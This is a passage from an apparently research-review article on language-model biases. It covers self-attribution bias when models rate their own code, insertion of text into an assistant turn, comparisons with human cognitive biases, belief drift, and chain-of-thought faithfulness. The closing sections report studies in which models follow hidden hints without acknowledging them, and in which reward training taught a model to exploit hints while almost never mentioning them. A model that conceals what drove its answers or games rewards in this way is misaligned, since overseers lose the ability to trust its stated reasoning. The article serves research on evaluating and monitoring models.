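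These results are better evidence of a bias than the ratings of Putin, since a patch either passes the tests or doesn't. They also control for the patch's content. The model has to see the patch to rate it, so any influence the content has is present in every format, including the baseline. The differences between formats therefore come from where the patch appears and who generated it.

### A label is not enough

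Khullar and colleagues found that explicitly telling a model it had written a patch had little effect on how it rated the patch. They put insecure patches in a user turn and said that the model itself had written them, said that another model had, or said nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Ratings shifted by a large amount only when the model had written the patch and the layout of the conversation implied that it had.

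This seems to contradict the experiment in which telling Gemma that an answer came from another model removed the bias, but the two groups changed the statement in different places. Kumaran and colleagues describe changing only the user's message in the Gemma experiment, so the answer itself apparently stayed in an assistant turn.

| Where the earlier work or answer appeared | Stated author | Result |
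|---|---|---|
| User turn | The model, another model, or nobody | Similar ratings (Khullar and colleagues) |
| Assistant turn | Nobody | More favourable ratings, mainly of the model's own work (Khullar and colleagues) |
| Assistant turn | The model | Much less switching (Kumaran and colleagues) |
| Assistant turn, apparently | Another model | No reduction in switching (Kumaran and colleagues) |

The two sets of results are compatible if saying that the model didn't write the text can cancel the effect of an assistant turn, but saying that it did write the text cannot create that effect in a user turn. Neither group tested every combination on one task, so the difference could also be due to the tasks, since rating a patch and choosing between two latitudes are quite different judgements.

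Placing a patch in an assistant turn also had little effect by itself. The researchers had models rate one another's patches in the same formats, and the favourable shifts were largest when the rater had generated the patch. They call such text on-policy, meaning that the model under test generated it in that interaction, and all other text off-policy. This comparison helps to rule out the explanation that follow-up questions simply elicit gentler ratings, since that effect would apply to any model's code.

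One of their comparisons is less convincing than it looks because the rater changed along with the author. They report that when GPT-5 rated its own code (on-policy), the AUROC was 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code (off-policy), the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both formats. Claude might be less prone to the bias whoever wrote the code. The tests that paired many raters with many authors are better evidence.

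With off-policy text, the bias can even reverse. In one test, models rated how harmful fixed texts about ethical dilemmas were, with the texts presented either as neutral material or as the models' own writing. According to the paper's text, shifts in the model's own favour were more common, but its per-model averages show that seven of the ten models were harsher on the texts presented as their own. Claude 3.5 Haiku was 0.74 points more lenient on a ten-point scale, and Gemma 3 27B was 2.42 points harsher. A model may disapprove of a dubious text when it appears in the model's own turn.

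Khullar and colleagues varied how much reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could write before it rated the harmfulness of code. Longer reasoning did not consistently change the bias, though the bias weakened in some cases. They suggest it weakened because the experiment removed the reasoning that had led to the work before the model rated it, which made the work less fully on-policy.

### Preferring one's own style

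A model might also rate its own work highly because it favours that kind of work, which researchers call self-preference. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier evidence that GPT-4 can recognize its own text and that models which recognize their own text better also tend to favour it. One proposed explanation involves perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. Models tend to give higher scores to text with low perplexity, and a model's own text is bound to be unsurprising to it. Self-preference may also be partly justified, since a strong model's answers are often better than a weak one's.

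Suppose, for example, that in a fresh context a model scores its own patch 7 and an equally good patch by another model 6. The extra point is self-preference. If the model scores its own patch 8.5 when the patch is in its previous turn, the additional 1.5 points are self-attribution bias. The patch's style hasn't changed, so a preference for that style can't explain the increase. Moving the patch to a fresh context would remove the self-attribution bias but not the self-preference.

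Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji found that a model's preference for its own name depended only on the identity that the prompt assigned. Self-attribution bias seems to need more than an assigned identity, since telling a model that it had written a patch hardly changed the rating.

### Words placed in a model's mouth

If on-policy text matters more than text with a label attached, a model must somehow distinguish what it would have written from what it would not. *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, examined how this might work. In one example, researchers asked Claude what word came to mind when it read a sentence, and forced it to answer with the unrelated word "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude called the word an accident.

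The researchers then repeated the exchange but changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. They had already identified the pattern of activations for the idea of bread, and they added it at a point before the forced word. The visible conversation was the same, but Claude now accepted "bread" as what it had intended and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern after the forced word did not have a similar effect. So the model's reply about what it had meant depended partly on internal activity from before the word appeared, not only on reading the words back.

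A model computes the same activations from the same text whoever wrote it, apart from tiny rounding differences. If Claude had picked "bread" itself by an unlikely draw, the conversation and the activations would be the same as when the experimenters inserted the word, so the result isn't evidence that a model remembers having written something. The activations do contain information about which words were likely at that point. In effect, a model can check whether it was likely to produce a word, and it can mistake an inserted word for its own if the word is likely enough.

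This may help explain why a model might treat its own code as its own more fully than another model's code in the same place. But the Anthropic experiment used single words that were wildly out of place, and nobody has shown that the same process is at work when a model rates a patch. The effect was also unreliable, and was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models notice longer insertions in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They began with trivial preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into an assistant turn. They checked whether the model returned to its usual preference, and separately asked it whether the text was its own.

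Without special prompting, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on how the experimenters made them, and never disowned text it had generated. With the most effective prompts, it identified 95% of inserted reasoning. Inserted reasoning turned the model away from its stable preference about half of the time, and the model returned to its usual answer in the other 48.6% of cases.

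Noticing an insertion and resisting it were almost unrelated across the models, with a correlation of 0.08. When another model rewrote the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models became much better at spotting it but hardly any better at resisting it. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text went against the model's usual preference. A model may therefore return to its usual answer because its preference is strong enough to override the text, not because it noticed that someone else wrote it.

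Models also use some poor cues to decide which text they wrote. On coding tasks, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim work that had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 picked up on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally added to another model's messages, and its answers changed when the experimenters removed the tags. When the experimenters only asked models to continue an altered conversation, almost none mentioned the alteration. A model's denial that it wrote a text is therefore weak evidence that it has a general sense of authorship, and its silence is weak evidence that it accepts the text as its own.

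### Why a supplied essay still works

Cummins and colleagues' finding that a supplied essay also shifts GPT-4o's ratings is compatible with the later results, because the experiments measured different things. In the essay experiment, the model rated Putin, and the essay contained many claims about him. In the choice experiment, the earlier text was one letter, which contained no information about latitudes. In the code experiment, the content was present in every format, so comparing the formats removed its influence. If a shift is the sum of an effect of content and an effect of authorship, the essay experiment shows that content has an effect, and the later experiments show that authorship does too.

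The two effects may also differ in size from task to task. A question about a politician's merits has no right answer, so 600 words of praise can change a model's opinion a lot, and authorship might add only a little. A model that can work out whether a patch is correct has less need to rely on the tone of the surrounding text, so the effect of authorship may be easier to see. This is a guess, but an experimenter could check it by measuring both effects on the same essay.

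The cues to authorship also differed. GPT-4o's essay about Putin was on-policy, but the model wrote it on request, so it did not express a choice the model had made on the merits. Gemma's answer about a latitude did express such a choice, as did a patch that a model submitted as its solution to a problem. If models treat text that expresses their choices as a commitment, they may treat a commissioned essay as less of one. Lehr and colleagues found that the shift grew when GPT-4o had a nominal choice, which suggests they do, although the wording of the request could also explain the larger shift.

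The studies also differed in which models they tested. Cummins and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, which in the choice experiment had the smallest bias of the four models towards its own visible answer and gave way most readily to opposing advice. Content and other people's opinions may influence GPT-4o unusually strongly, which would make an effect of authorship harder to detect. Newer models might also treat a supplied essay differently, because some of them can tell that they did not write an inserted passage.

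The results rule out the claim that only content matters, at least for answers and code. They are consistent with the broader context view, because the turn markers and the words that make a text recognizable as the model's own are also context. They fit the human-like view because a model favours its own choice over an identical choice by someone else. They also fit the character view, because a character has reason to stand by lines that sound like its own and to disown others. A test could separate the human-like and character views by changing the character while keeping the text and its position the same, for instance by casting the model as an independent auditor before it wrote the patch. If the auditor was as lenient with its own failing code as the ordinary assistant, the bias would not depend on the character the model was playing.

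## How closely do models' errors match human errors?

Human biases are a good default for which errors an evaluator should look for only if a model errs in the same direction as people and to about the same degree. Researchers have found human errors that models share, exaggerate, or avoid, as well as errors that people don't make, sometimes in the same model.

### The same error

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sixteen questions that psychologists had used to document biases in people. Six questions concerned preferences, such as how to weigh a gamble against a sure gain, and ten concerned beliefs, such as how likely an event is. The researchers asked each model each question 100 times and classed each answer as rational, human-like (wrong in the way most people are) or neither.

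One preference question has two parts. In the first, you have been given $1,000 and must choose between an even chance of winning another $1,000 and a certain gain of $500. In the second, you have been given $2,000 and must choose between an even chance of losing $1,000 and a certain loss of $500. In both parts, the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000, and the certain option leaves you with $1,500. Most people take the certain option in the first part and gamble in the second, because they see the first as a gain and the second as a loss. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs. Both parts were in a single prompt, so each model's first choice was in its context window when it made the second, and a tendency to repeat that choice would have prevented the error.

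The table shows how often the strongest model in each family gave the typical human answer to the six preference questions.

| Human tendency | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling to avoid a loss but not to make a gain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Weighing losses more heavily than gains | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Giving small probabilities too much weight | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
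| Judging a choice in isolation from related ones | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Preferring known odds to unknown odds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Being more impatient about the near future than the distant future | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

On the belief questions, the same models were mostly rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mainly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five. An evaluator who always predicted the typical human answer would have matched the majority of a model's answers in 15 of the 24 model-question pairs for preferences, but in only 7 of the 40 for beliefs. Five of those seven were Llama's.

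Bini and colleagues found that the newer large models gave human-like answers to questions about preferences 27 percentage points more often than their predecessors, and rational answers to questions about beliefs 41 points more often. They conjecture that training on human ratings makes a model's preferences more human, while more data and computing power make its beliefs more accurate. All twelve models they tested date from 2022 to 2024, so the trend may not have continued.

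Newer models do share at least one human tendency, favouring existing arrangements. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes how Wynes, Shah and Milardović, of the University of Waterloo, tested chatbots on policy trade-offs. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios and ran each with the trade-off set at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, once as a new plan and once as an existing one. In one version of a scenario, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. In the other version, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it.

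Six chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. Differences between the chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. Change has drawbacks, so an adviser may reasonably ask more of a new policy than of an old one, but those drawbacks would have to be large to justify a gap of this size. The experiment also didn't measure how far people would shift on the same dilemmas, so it shows only that the chatbots lean in the same direction as people. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the bias, though the researchers didn't build those questions as matched pairs.

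### A stronger error

People often judge harm they cause by acting to be worse than equal harm they allow by doing nothing. Psychologists call this omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that models show this bias more strongly than people do. According to the preprint, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, their first study compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models, which included GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, either gave advice or answered as if they were research participants.

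The models endorsed inaction more often than people did when following a moral rule conflicted with producing the best outcome, but they were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. An evaluator who expected the models to respond as people do would have underestimated their reluctance to act and overestimated their selfishness.

A second study found that most of the models also tended to answer "no". This is easy to confuse with omission bias because "no" usually means doing nothing. To separate the two, an experimenter has to ask each question both ways. Suppose a model advises a doctor to break a patient's confidence 30% of the time when asked "Should she break it?" and 60% of the time when asked "Should she keep it?" The average of 45% shows a slight preference for inaction, while the 30-point gap shows a larger preference for "no". An evaluator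 who asked only the first question would attribute the 30% figure entirely to the model's view of the dilemma.

Cheung and colleagues also tested everyday conflicts that people had posted on Reddit. 404 Media reports that the wording changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. PsyPost describes the bias as absent in people, but if 4.6 points is distinguishable from zero, the models' bias may instead be a strong version of a very slight human tendency. GPT-4o was an exception, according to an earlier abstract of the study.

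Cheung and colleagues report some evidence that both biases come from the later training that turns a model into an assistant. But Itzhak and colleagues found that a model's pattern of biases depends more on pretraining than on instruction data. Both findings could be right, because the groups measured different biases and Itzhak and colleagues looked at the overall pattern across 32 of them.

The tendency to say "no" also complicates the result on policy advice. In the turbine example, "no" leaves things as they are whether the staffer asks about introducing the pause or repealing it, so a chatbot that simply favoured "no" would appear to favour the status quo. The scenarios came in two phrasings, which may have guarded against this, but an evaluator would want to see the results for each phrasing separately.

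Models also err more strongly than people where the right choice is less open to dispute. In a game that PsyPost describes, players choose between baskets of hidden prizes and spend points to reveal what is inside. Researchers varied whether the game set one option as the default, suggested it or highlighted it. These nudges, even misleading ones, influenced the models far more than they influenced people.

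### No error

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reused a task that 1,451 Americans had done shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win a particular state. They then rated combinations, such as Trump winning both Ohio and Missouri, or Trump winning Nevada or Biden winning Georgia. Each person made 78 judgements about three states.

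The researchers compared 553 of these people with GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. For each person, they told GPT-5 to answer as someone of the same age, gender, education and home state, such as a 54-year-old woman with a bachelor's degree living in Ohio. They gave it the original instructions, which asked for first impressions, and told it to answer as if the election result were still unknown.

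Probability theory doesn't determine how likely Trump was to win Ohio, but it does limit how the answers can fit together:

*P*(*A*) + *P*(not *A*) = 1,

*P*(*A* and *B*) ≤ *P*(*A*),

*P*(*A* or *B*) ≥ *P*(*A*).

The researchers treated a Biden win as the complement of a Trump win, so the two probabilities for a state should add up to 1. Someone commits a conjunction fallacy if they rate "A and B" as more likely than A or B alone, and the fallacy is double if they rate it as more likely than each of the two. They commit a disjunction fallacy if they rate "A or B" as less likely than one of its parts.

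| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 1, two outcomes in one state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average distance from 1, four outcomes in two states | 1.250 | 0.00108 |
| Judgements of "and" that contained a fallacy | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those fallacies that were double | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Judgements of "or" that contained a fallacy | 57.5% | 18.7% |

People's answers were very incoherent. Missing the correct total of 1 by 1.25 is like giving a probability of about 56% to each of four outcomes when only one can happen. GPT-5 made almost no errors on the sums, and about a third as many as people on "and" and "or". On average, it put Trump 82 points ahead in Missouri and 39 points behind in Michigan, so it wasn't achieving this by answering 50% every time.

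GPT-5's training data probably included the election result, but that doesn't explain why its answers were coherent. It put Trump 10 points ahead in Georgia, which Biden won. When Imannezhad and colleagues repeated the task with 100 of the personas, asking about unnamed candidates in 2028, the rate of conjunction fallacies fell to 12.9%.

Among the remaining errors, personas that committed more conjunction fallacies also committed more disjunction fallacies, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 in people. Imannezhad and colleagues take this as a sign of a single mechanism, and note that it resembles an early theory of judgement based on the mathematics of quantum physics. They acknowledge that the correlation could be an artefact of the low error rates.

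Algebra might explain the correlation too. Suppose GPT-5 gives Trump a 65% chance of winning Ohio, 90% for Missouri and 67% for both. The last number is 2 points too high, because he can't be more likely to win both states than to win Ohio. If GPT-5's probabilities for opposite outcomes add up to 100%, it will give Biden 35% for Ohio and 33% for at least one of the two states, which is 2 points too low. A judge that is always consistent in this way will commit a matching disjunction fallacy for every conjunction fallacy. This would make the two rates almost equal, as they are, whatever caused the original errors.

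GPT-5's sums may be near-perfect partly because it could see its earlier answers. To imitate human memory, the researchers let it see only the persona and the last seven questions with its answers. But the task began with the six questions about single states, so when GPT-5 answered the second of the two Ohio questions, one about Trump and one about Biden, it could still see its answer to the first. It could subtract that answer from 1 to get the second, which would satisfy the norm. People also answered these questions close together, and their sums still missed 1 by 0.248, so the contrast with GPT-5 remains. Asking each question in a fresh context would show how much of GPT-5's coherence depends on seeing its earlier answers.

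The comparison has other limits. GPT-5 can reason before it replies, and the researchers left that setting at its default, so they may have compared people's first impressions with a model's calculations. The personas' age, gender and education also had no clear effect on how often GPT-5 committed either fallacy. As in the essay experiment, the runs are therefore closer to repetitions by one model than to a sample of people. Imannezhad and colleagues argue that their result is conservative because making the set-up more human should, if anything, have increased GPT-5's errors. That argument would be stronger if the personas had changed its answers.

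Coherent forecasts can also be inaccurate. A forecaster who gives one candidate a 90% chance and the other 10% is coherent even if the second candidate wins easily. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the more general point in the title of their article, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

### Errors that people don't make

Older models often failed the psychologists' tests in ways that people don't. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, gave seven models twelve reasoning tasks, ten times each. The smallest model, Llama 2 7B, answered wrongly 77.5% of the time, but only 16.7% of its answers contained the error the task was designed to reveal in people. GPT-4 was wrong about a fifth of the time and made the typical human error in 4.2% of its answers. Most of the other mistakes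 were illogical reasoning or false arithmetic. In one puzzle, Google's Bard worked out that it had to turn over both letters 3 and 4, then answered with only letter 4.

The same model also often gave different answers to the same question. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi count this as another kind of irrationality. But psychologists usually ask each person only once, so nobody knows how much people would vary if they could forget the question and answer it again.

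Illogical answers became rarer as models improved. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe earlier work by Hagendorff and colleagues in which OpenAI's models went through three stages as they grew. At first most of their answers were odd, then most were the intuitive but wrong answers that people give, and finally most were correct. On such tasks, models may resemble people only at an intermediate stage of development. The later models that Bini and colleagues tested gave answers that were neither rational nor human-like on only a few questions, mainly the one about small probabilities.

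Recent models still make errors that humans don't typically make, but these can be harder to notice. A model that answers "no" to a yes–no question may be favoring the word "no", the second option (where "no" usually appears), or the verdict that "no" expresses. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these possibilities by varying the order of the answers, their labels, and whether the question asked about approving or opposing something. It tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on twenty moral dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials.

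The largest apparent preferences for "yes" or "no" came almost entirely from the word and its position. Several of the newest models would pass an ordinary test, because their answers hardly changed when Huang reversed the question, but they still favoured one verdict whatever label stood for it. If a model leans 20 points towards one verdict and 20 points towards the word that expresses the other, reversing the question will show no bias because the two effects cancel out. Asking the models to reason first changed the mix of effects without removing them.

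Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgements. They conclude that earlier comparisons between models and people on such tasks are unreliable. Huang's results suggest that researchers could avoid this problem by having models state their decisions in free text and using a second model to sort the replies. The results of this method had a median correlation of 0.87 with a separate graded measure of each model's view.

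### Answers from memory

Many of the tests in these studies are decades old and appear with their answers in many textbooks, so a model may be repeating answers from its training data. The famous Monty Hall problem is a good example. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that he knows has no prize behind it, and the contestant may then switch. Switching wins two times in three, but most people think it makes no difference. GPT-3.5 got only a third of Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's questions right overall, but it solved this one in all 20 runs. It solved the hospital problem, a less famous question about sample size, in 2 of 10 runs.

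An evaluator can test for recitation by changing the problem so that the famous answer is wrong. Suppose that the host doesn't know where the prize is, opens one of the other two doors at random, and happens to reveal no prize. The chance that the contestant's own door has the prize is now

(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2,

so switching gains nothing. A model that still recommends switching because it wins two times in three is probably repeating the textbook.

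Rewording a problem to make it easier can also reveal that a model is reciting a memorized answer. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi included versions of three puzzles that psychologists had reworded to make them easier for people. On a puzzle about interpreting a medical test, the easier wording raised Claude 2's score from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. But on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over, GPT-4's score fell from 9 to 6 and Claude 2's from 6 to 4. With only ten runs each, those drops could be due to chance, but they would also be expected if the models had learned the original puzzle better than the logic behind it. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also mention that GPT-3's performance dropped sharply after small changes in wording.

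Memorized text could even explain the main pattern that Bini and colleagues found, in which models are rational about beliefs but human-like about preferences. Textbooks give the correct answer to a question about probability and explain why most people get it wrong. For a question about preferences, they mainly report what most people choose. A model that repeated this text would show the same pattern even without training on human ratings.

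One of Bini and colleagues' experiments fits this suspicion. To reduce the models' biases, they gave the models a summary of prospect theory, the best-known account of how people choose between risks, and told them to avoid the mistakes it describes. Rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points and human-like answers rose by about 20. Bini and colleagues blame information overload, but a detailed procedure for choosing rationally had no such effect, so the amount of text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Describing the bias may have prompted the models to reproduce it, much as naming Asch's experiment made one of the models Bose tested conform.

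Their forecasting task is harder to explain by memory, because the data were new. They generated random series in which each value depends partly on the one before:

*x*ₜ = *μ* + *ρx*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ.

Here *μ* is a constant (zero in this task), *ε*ₜ is random noise, and *ρ* measures how much of one value carries over to the next. If *ρ* is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast for the next one is 10. People typically overestimate *ρ* and would forecast something higher. The models saw a chart of 40 values and forecast the next ones. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to correct one step ahead, while smaller models from the same families overestimated *ρ* as people do. Five steps ahead, the large models also overestimated it. Giving them the formula made their one-step forecasts worse, which doesn't happen with people.

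So recitation does not fully explain either the large models' rational answers about beliefs or the human-like errors. GPT-5 also stayed coherent when the 2020 election was replaced with an imaginary one in 2028. Schröder and colleagues, however, found that older models closely matched people on familiar moral scenarios but stopped doing so when small changes reversed the meaning. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) made it practical to test models on new items by building a system that generates them. They used it to produce 30,000 tests for 30 biases.

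### How far human biases predict a model's errors

Human biases are an unreliable default for predicting models' errors. They predict some errors that models don't make, such as incoherent probabilities from GPT-5, and miss others that models do make, such as a preference for one verdict that disappears when the evaluator reverses the question. Even when a model errs in the same direction as people, the size of the error can be very different, as with the reluctance to act in moral dilemmas.

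Assuming that a model has human biases can make judgements worse. For example, a company might assume that a model overestimates the chance of two things happening together, as people do, and lower all the model's estimates to compensate. If the estimates were already coherent, the correction would introduce the kind of error it was meant to remove. A company that tests only for human biases may also miss other errors. It may approve a model for screening complaints without finding out that the model's decisions depend on whether the form asks if a complaint should be upheld or dismissed.

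Results also don't carry over reliably between models or tasks. In Bini and colleagues' test, GPT-4 never showed the human pattern of impatience and Claude 3 Opus always did, though both were leading models at about the same time. An evaluator should therefore treat a human bias as a hypothesis about a particular model doing a particular task. Research on human biases is still useful as a checklist, especially for preferences and advice, where models have matched people more often than they have on probability. In the essay experiment, an evaluator could have used it to decide to look for a shift in favour of whatever the model had just praised, but not to predict that GPT-4o's ratings would move by a point or more.

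## Has the reasoning changed, or only the wording?

The three views of the Putin result also differ on how far a consistency shift should extend. If something in GPT-4o works like human dissonance, praising Putin should change its judgement of him and anything that depends on that judgement. If the essay only makes favourable words more probable, the effect may be limited to the rating. On the character view, the new judgement belongs to the author implied by the text, so it should affect whatever that author says or does next and disappear when the model plays someone else. A higher rating is consistent with all three views, so an evaluator needs other evidence to tell them apart.

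### What counts as a change of reasoning

Suppose a model rates a patch 8 out of 10, a user points out that the patch crashes on an empty list, and the model lowers its rating to 3. Four observations would suggest that the model's reasoning has changed. First, the rating changes because of relevant evidence, so an equally long remark about the patch's formatting doesn't have the same effect. Second, the change is about the right size, which Bayes' rule can determine when the probabilities are known, as in the experiment on advice. Third, the model's other answers change to match the new rating, so it predicts that a test with an empty list will fail and stops recommending the patch. Fourth, the change appears in internal measures, such as the probability the model gives to each possible rating, as well as in the stated rating.

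Carry-over and internal measures indicate whether more than the wording has changed, while cause and size indicate whether there was a good reason for the change. Either can be true without the other. For example, a student who talks himself into liking a dull task and then volunteers to do it again has changed more than his wording, though he has learned nothing new about the task.

GPT-4o received no new facts about Putin, so its ratings should have stayed about the same. It is unclear whether the shift went beyond the wording, because Lehr and colleagues collected only ratings, with no choices that depended on them, and had no access to the model's activations.

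To test whether a model's reasoning has changed, an evaluator can ask the question again in a new conversation that includes the evidence but leaves out the model's earlier verdict. Suppose a model correctly changes its legal advice after a user shows it a court ruling that strikes down a law. If it gives the new advice again when shown only the ruling, it didn't need its own earlier words to reach it. Repeating the question without the ruling is a poor test by itself, because a model without memory loses good reasons along with bad ones. It will go back to the old advice, just as it would if its judgement had shifted only because it wrote an essay.

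### Beliefs that drift in a predictable direction

Evaluators often don't know the right answer to a question, or how much a piece of evidence should count. One consequence of Bayes' rule gives them a check that requires neither. A judge who follows the rule can expect to change its mind, but it can't expect to change it in a particular direction. Suppose a judge thinks that a bill has a 70% chance of passing and is about to read a committee's report. A favourable report would raise the figure to 90%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 50%. If the judge considers the two equally likely, its average future estimate is 70%, the same as its present one. If it thought that a favourable report had a 75% chance, the average would be

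0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.80,

and the judge should have raised its estimate to 80% already. Statisticians call a sequence of estimates with this property a martingale.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this property to test reasoning. They had six models reason about forecasting questions, about opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments, and about whether a conference would accept a paper. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and scored the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted the line

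Δ*b* = *β*₁*b* + *β*₀ + *ε*,

where *b* is the belief before a step, Δ*b* is the change during it, and *ε* is whatever the line leaves unexplained. The slope *β*₁ is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a judge who follows Bayes' rule. Suppose that *β*₁ is 0.1 and *β*₀ is −0.05. A belief of 0.8 then rises to 0.83 on average, and a belief of 0.2 falls to 0.17, so the reasoning tends to strengthen whichever opinion the model started with.

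The researchers call this belief entrenchment, and they found positive scores in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions in which a model reasoned by itself. The average score per step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. These scores are small, but the effect can build up over many steps. The outcomes of the forecasting questions were known by then, and forecasts tended to be less accurate when scores were further from zero.

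The drift may have been partly in the wording. Writers often open an argument cautiously and end with a verdict. A model whose probabilities never moved could still write a text that another model scores at 0.6 near the beginning and 0.8 at the end. He and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only expressed beliefs. Some of their results are also odd for a measure of entrenchment. Telling the models to stick to their initial view should have raised the scores, but on paper reviews it produced negative scores for three of the six models. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

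Random error in the measurements is an unlikely explanation for the positive scores, because it pushes the slope the other way. If one reading happens to be too high, the next will probably be lower, which looks like a correction. According to *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a perfectly rational agent would then have a slope of

−*σ*² / (Var(*b*) + *σ*²),

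where *σ*² is the variance of the measurement error and Var(*b*) is the variance of the agent's true beliefs. With a variance of 0.01 for the error and 0.04 for the beliefs, the slope is −0.2, and the agent appears to overreact to everything it reads. The slope also misses some drift altogether. If every belief rose by 0.05 at each step, anyone could predict the changes, but the slope would be zero. An evaluator should therefore check *β*₀ as well.

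Researchers can avoid the second model's scoring by reading a model's answer probabilities directly. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers still in the context window. The model received no new information about the question between answers, yet its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers started the list of past answers with ones the model had given in separate conversations. They suggest that this list summarises the model's uncertainty, and that a short list does so too weakly to keep the probabilities steady. They report that Falck and colleagues had earlier found predictable drift in artificial tasks, such as generating random numbers, and had concluded that language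 models are not Bayesian in general. Kim and colleagues think the failure is mostly temporary on ordinary questions, though they note that steady averages are necessary for Bayesian behaviour but don't prove it.

Predictable drift is evidence of an error, but a model can pass this test for it and still have an extreme consistency bias. Suppose a model answers A with 70% probability and B with 30%, then repeats its first answer with complete confidence. The average probability of A on later answers is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so there is no drift on average. Yet in every run, the model becomes certain of an answer it picked at random.

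In the essay experiment, the drift is visible because the experimenters chose which essay GPT-4o would write. Anyone who knew which essay they had requested could predict which way the next rating would move. If a judge followed Bayes' rule, its ratings would not be predictable in this way unless the request was evidence about Putin.

### When an irrelevant hint changes the answer

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering, helps explain why it changed its answer only if the text is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually determined the answer. The model generates this text from the same context window as its answer, so a favourable essay that makes a high rating more probable will probably make favourable reasons more probable too. The reasoning will then read like a considered change of mind.

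Researchers test faithfulness by planting a known cause. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an irrelevant hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they planted cues, such as a suggested answer or a pattern in the position of the correct options, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them.

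Newer models write much longer reasoning, and developers train them to do so by rewarding correct final answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models with six kinds of hint. By Young's account, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

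Young extended the test to 12 models whose parameters are publicly available, using 498 questions on academic subjects. One kind of hint, which is directly relevant to consistency shifts, was a false statement that the model had picked a particular option in a previous conversation. The others cited a Stanford professor, put an answer key in the question's metadata, included the answer that the automatic grader would mark correct, gave an answer obtained by unauthorized access, or moved the wrong answer to the first position. Young left the last kind out of the main comparison because it added no text that a model could mention.

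Young classified the reasoning in two ways. One used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other used a program that searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to three other models.

| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
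| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
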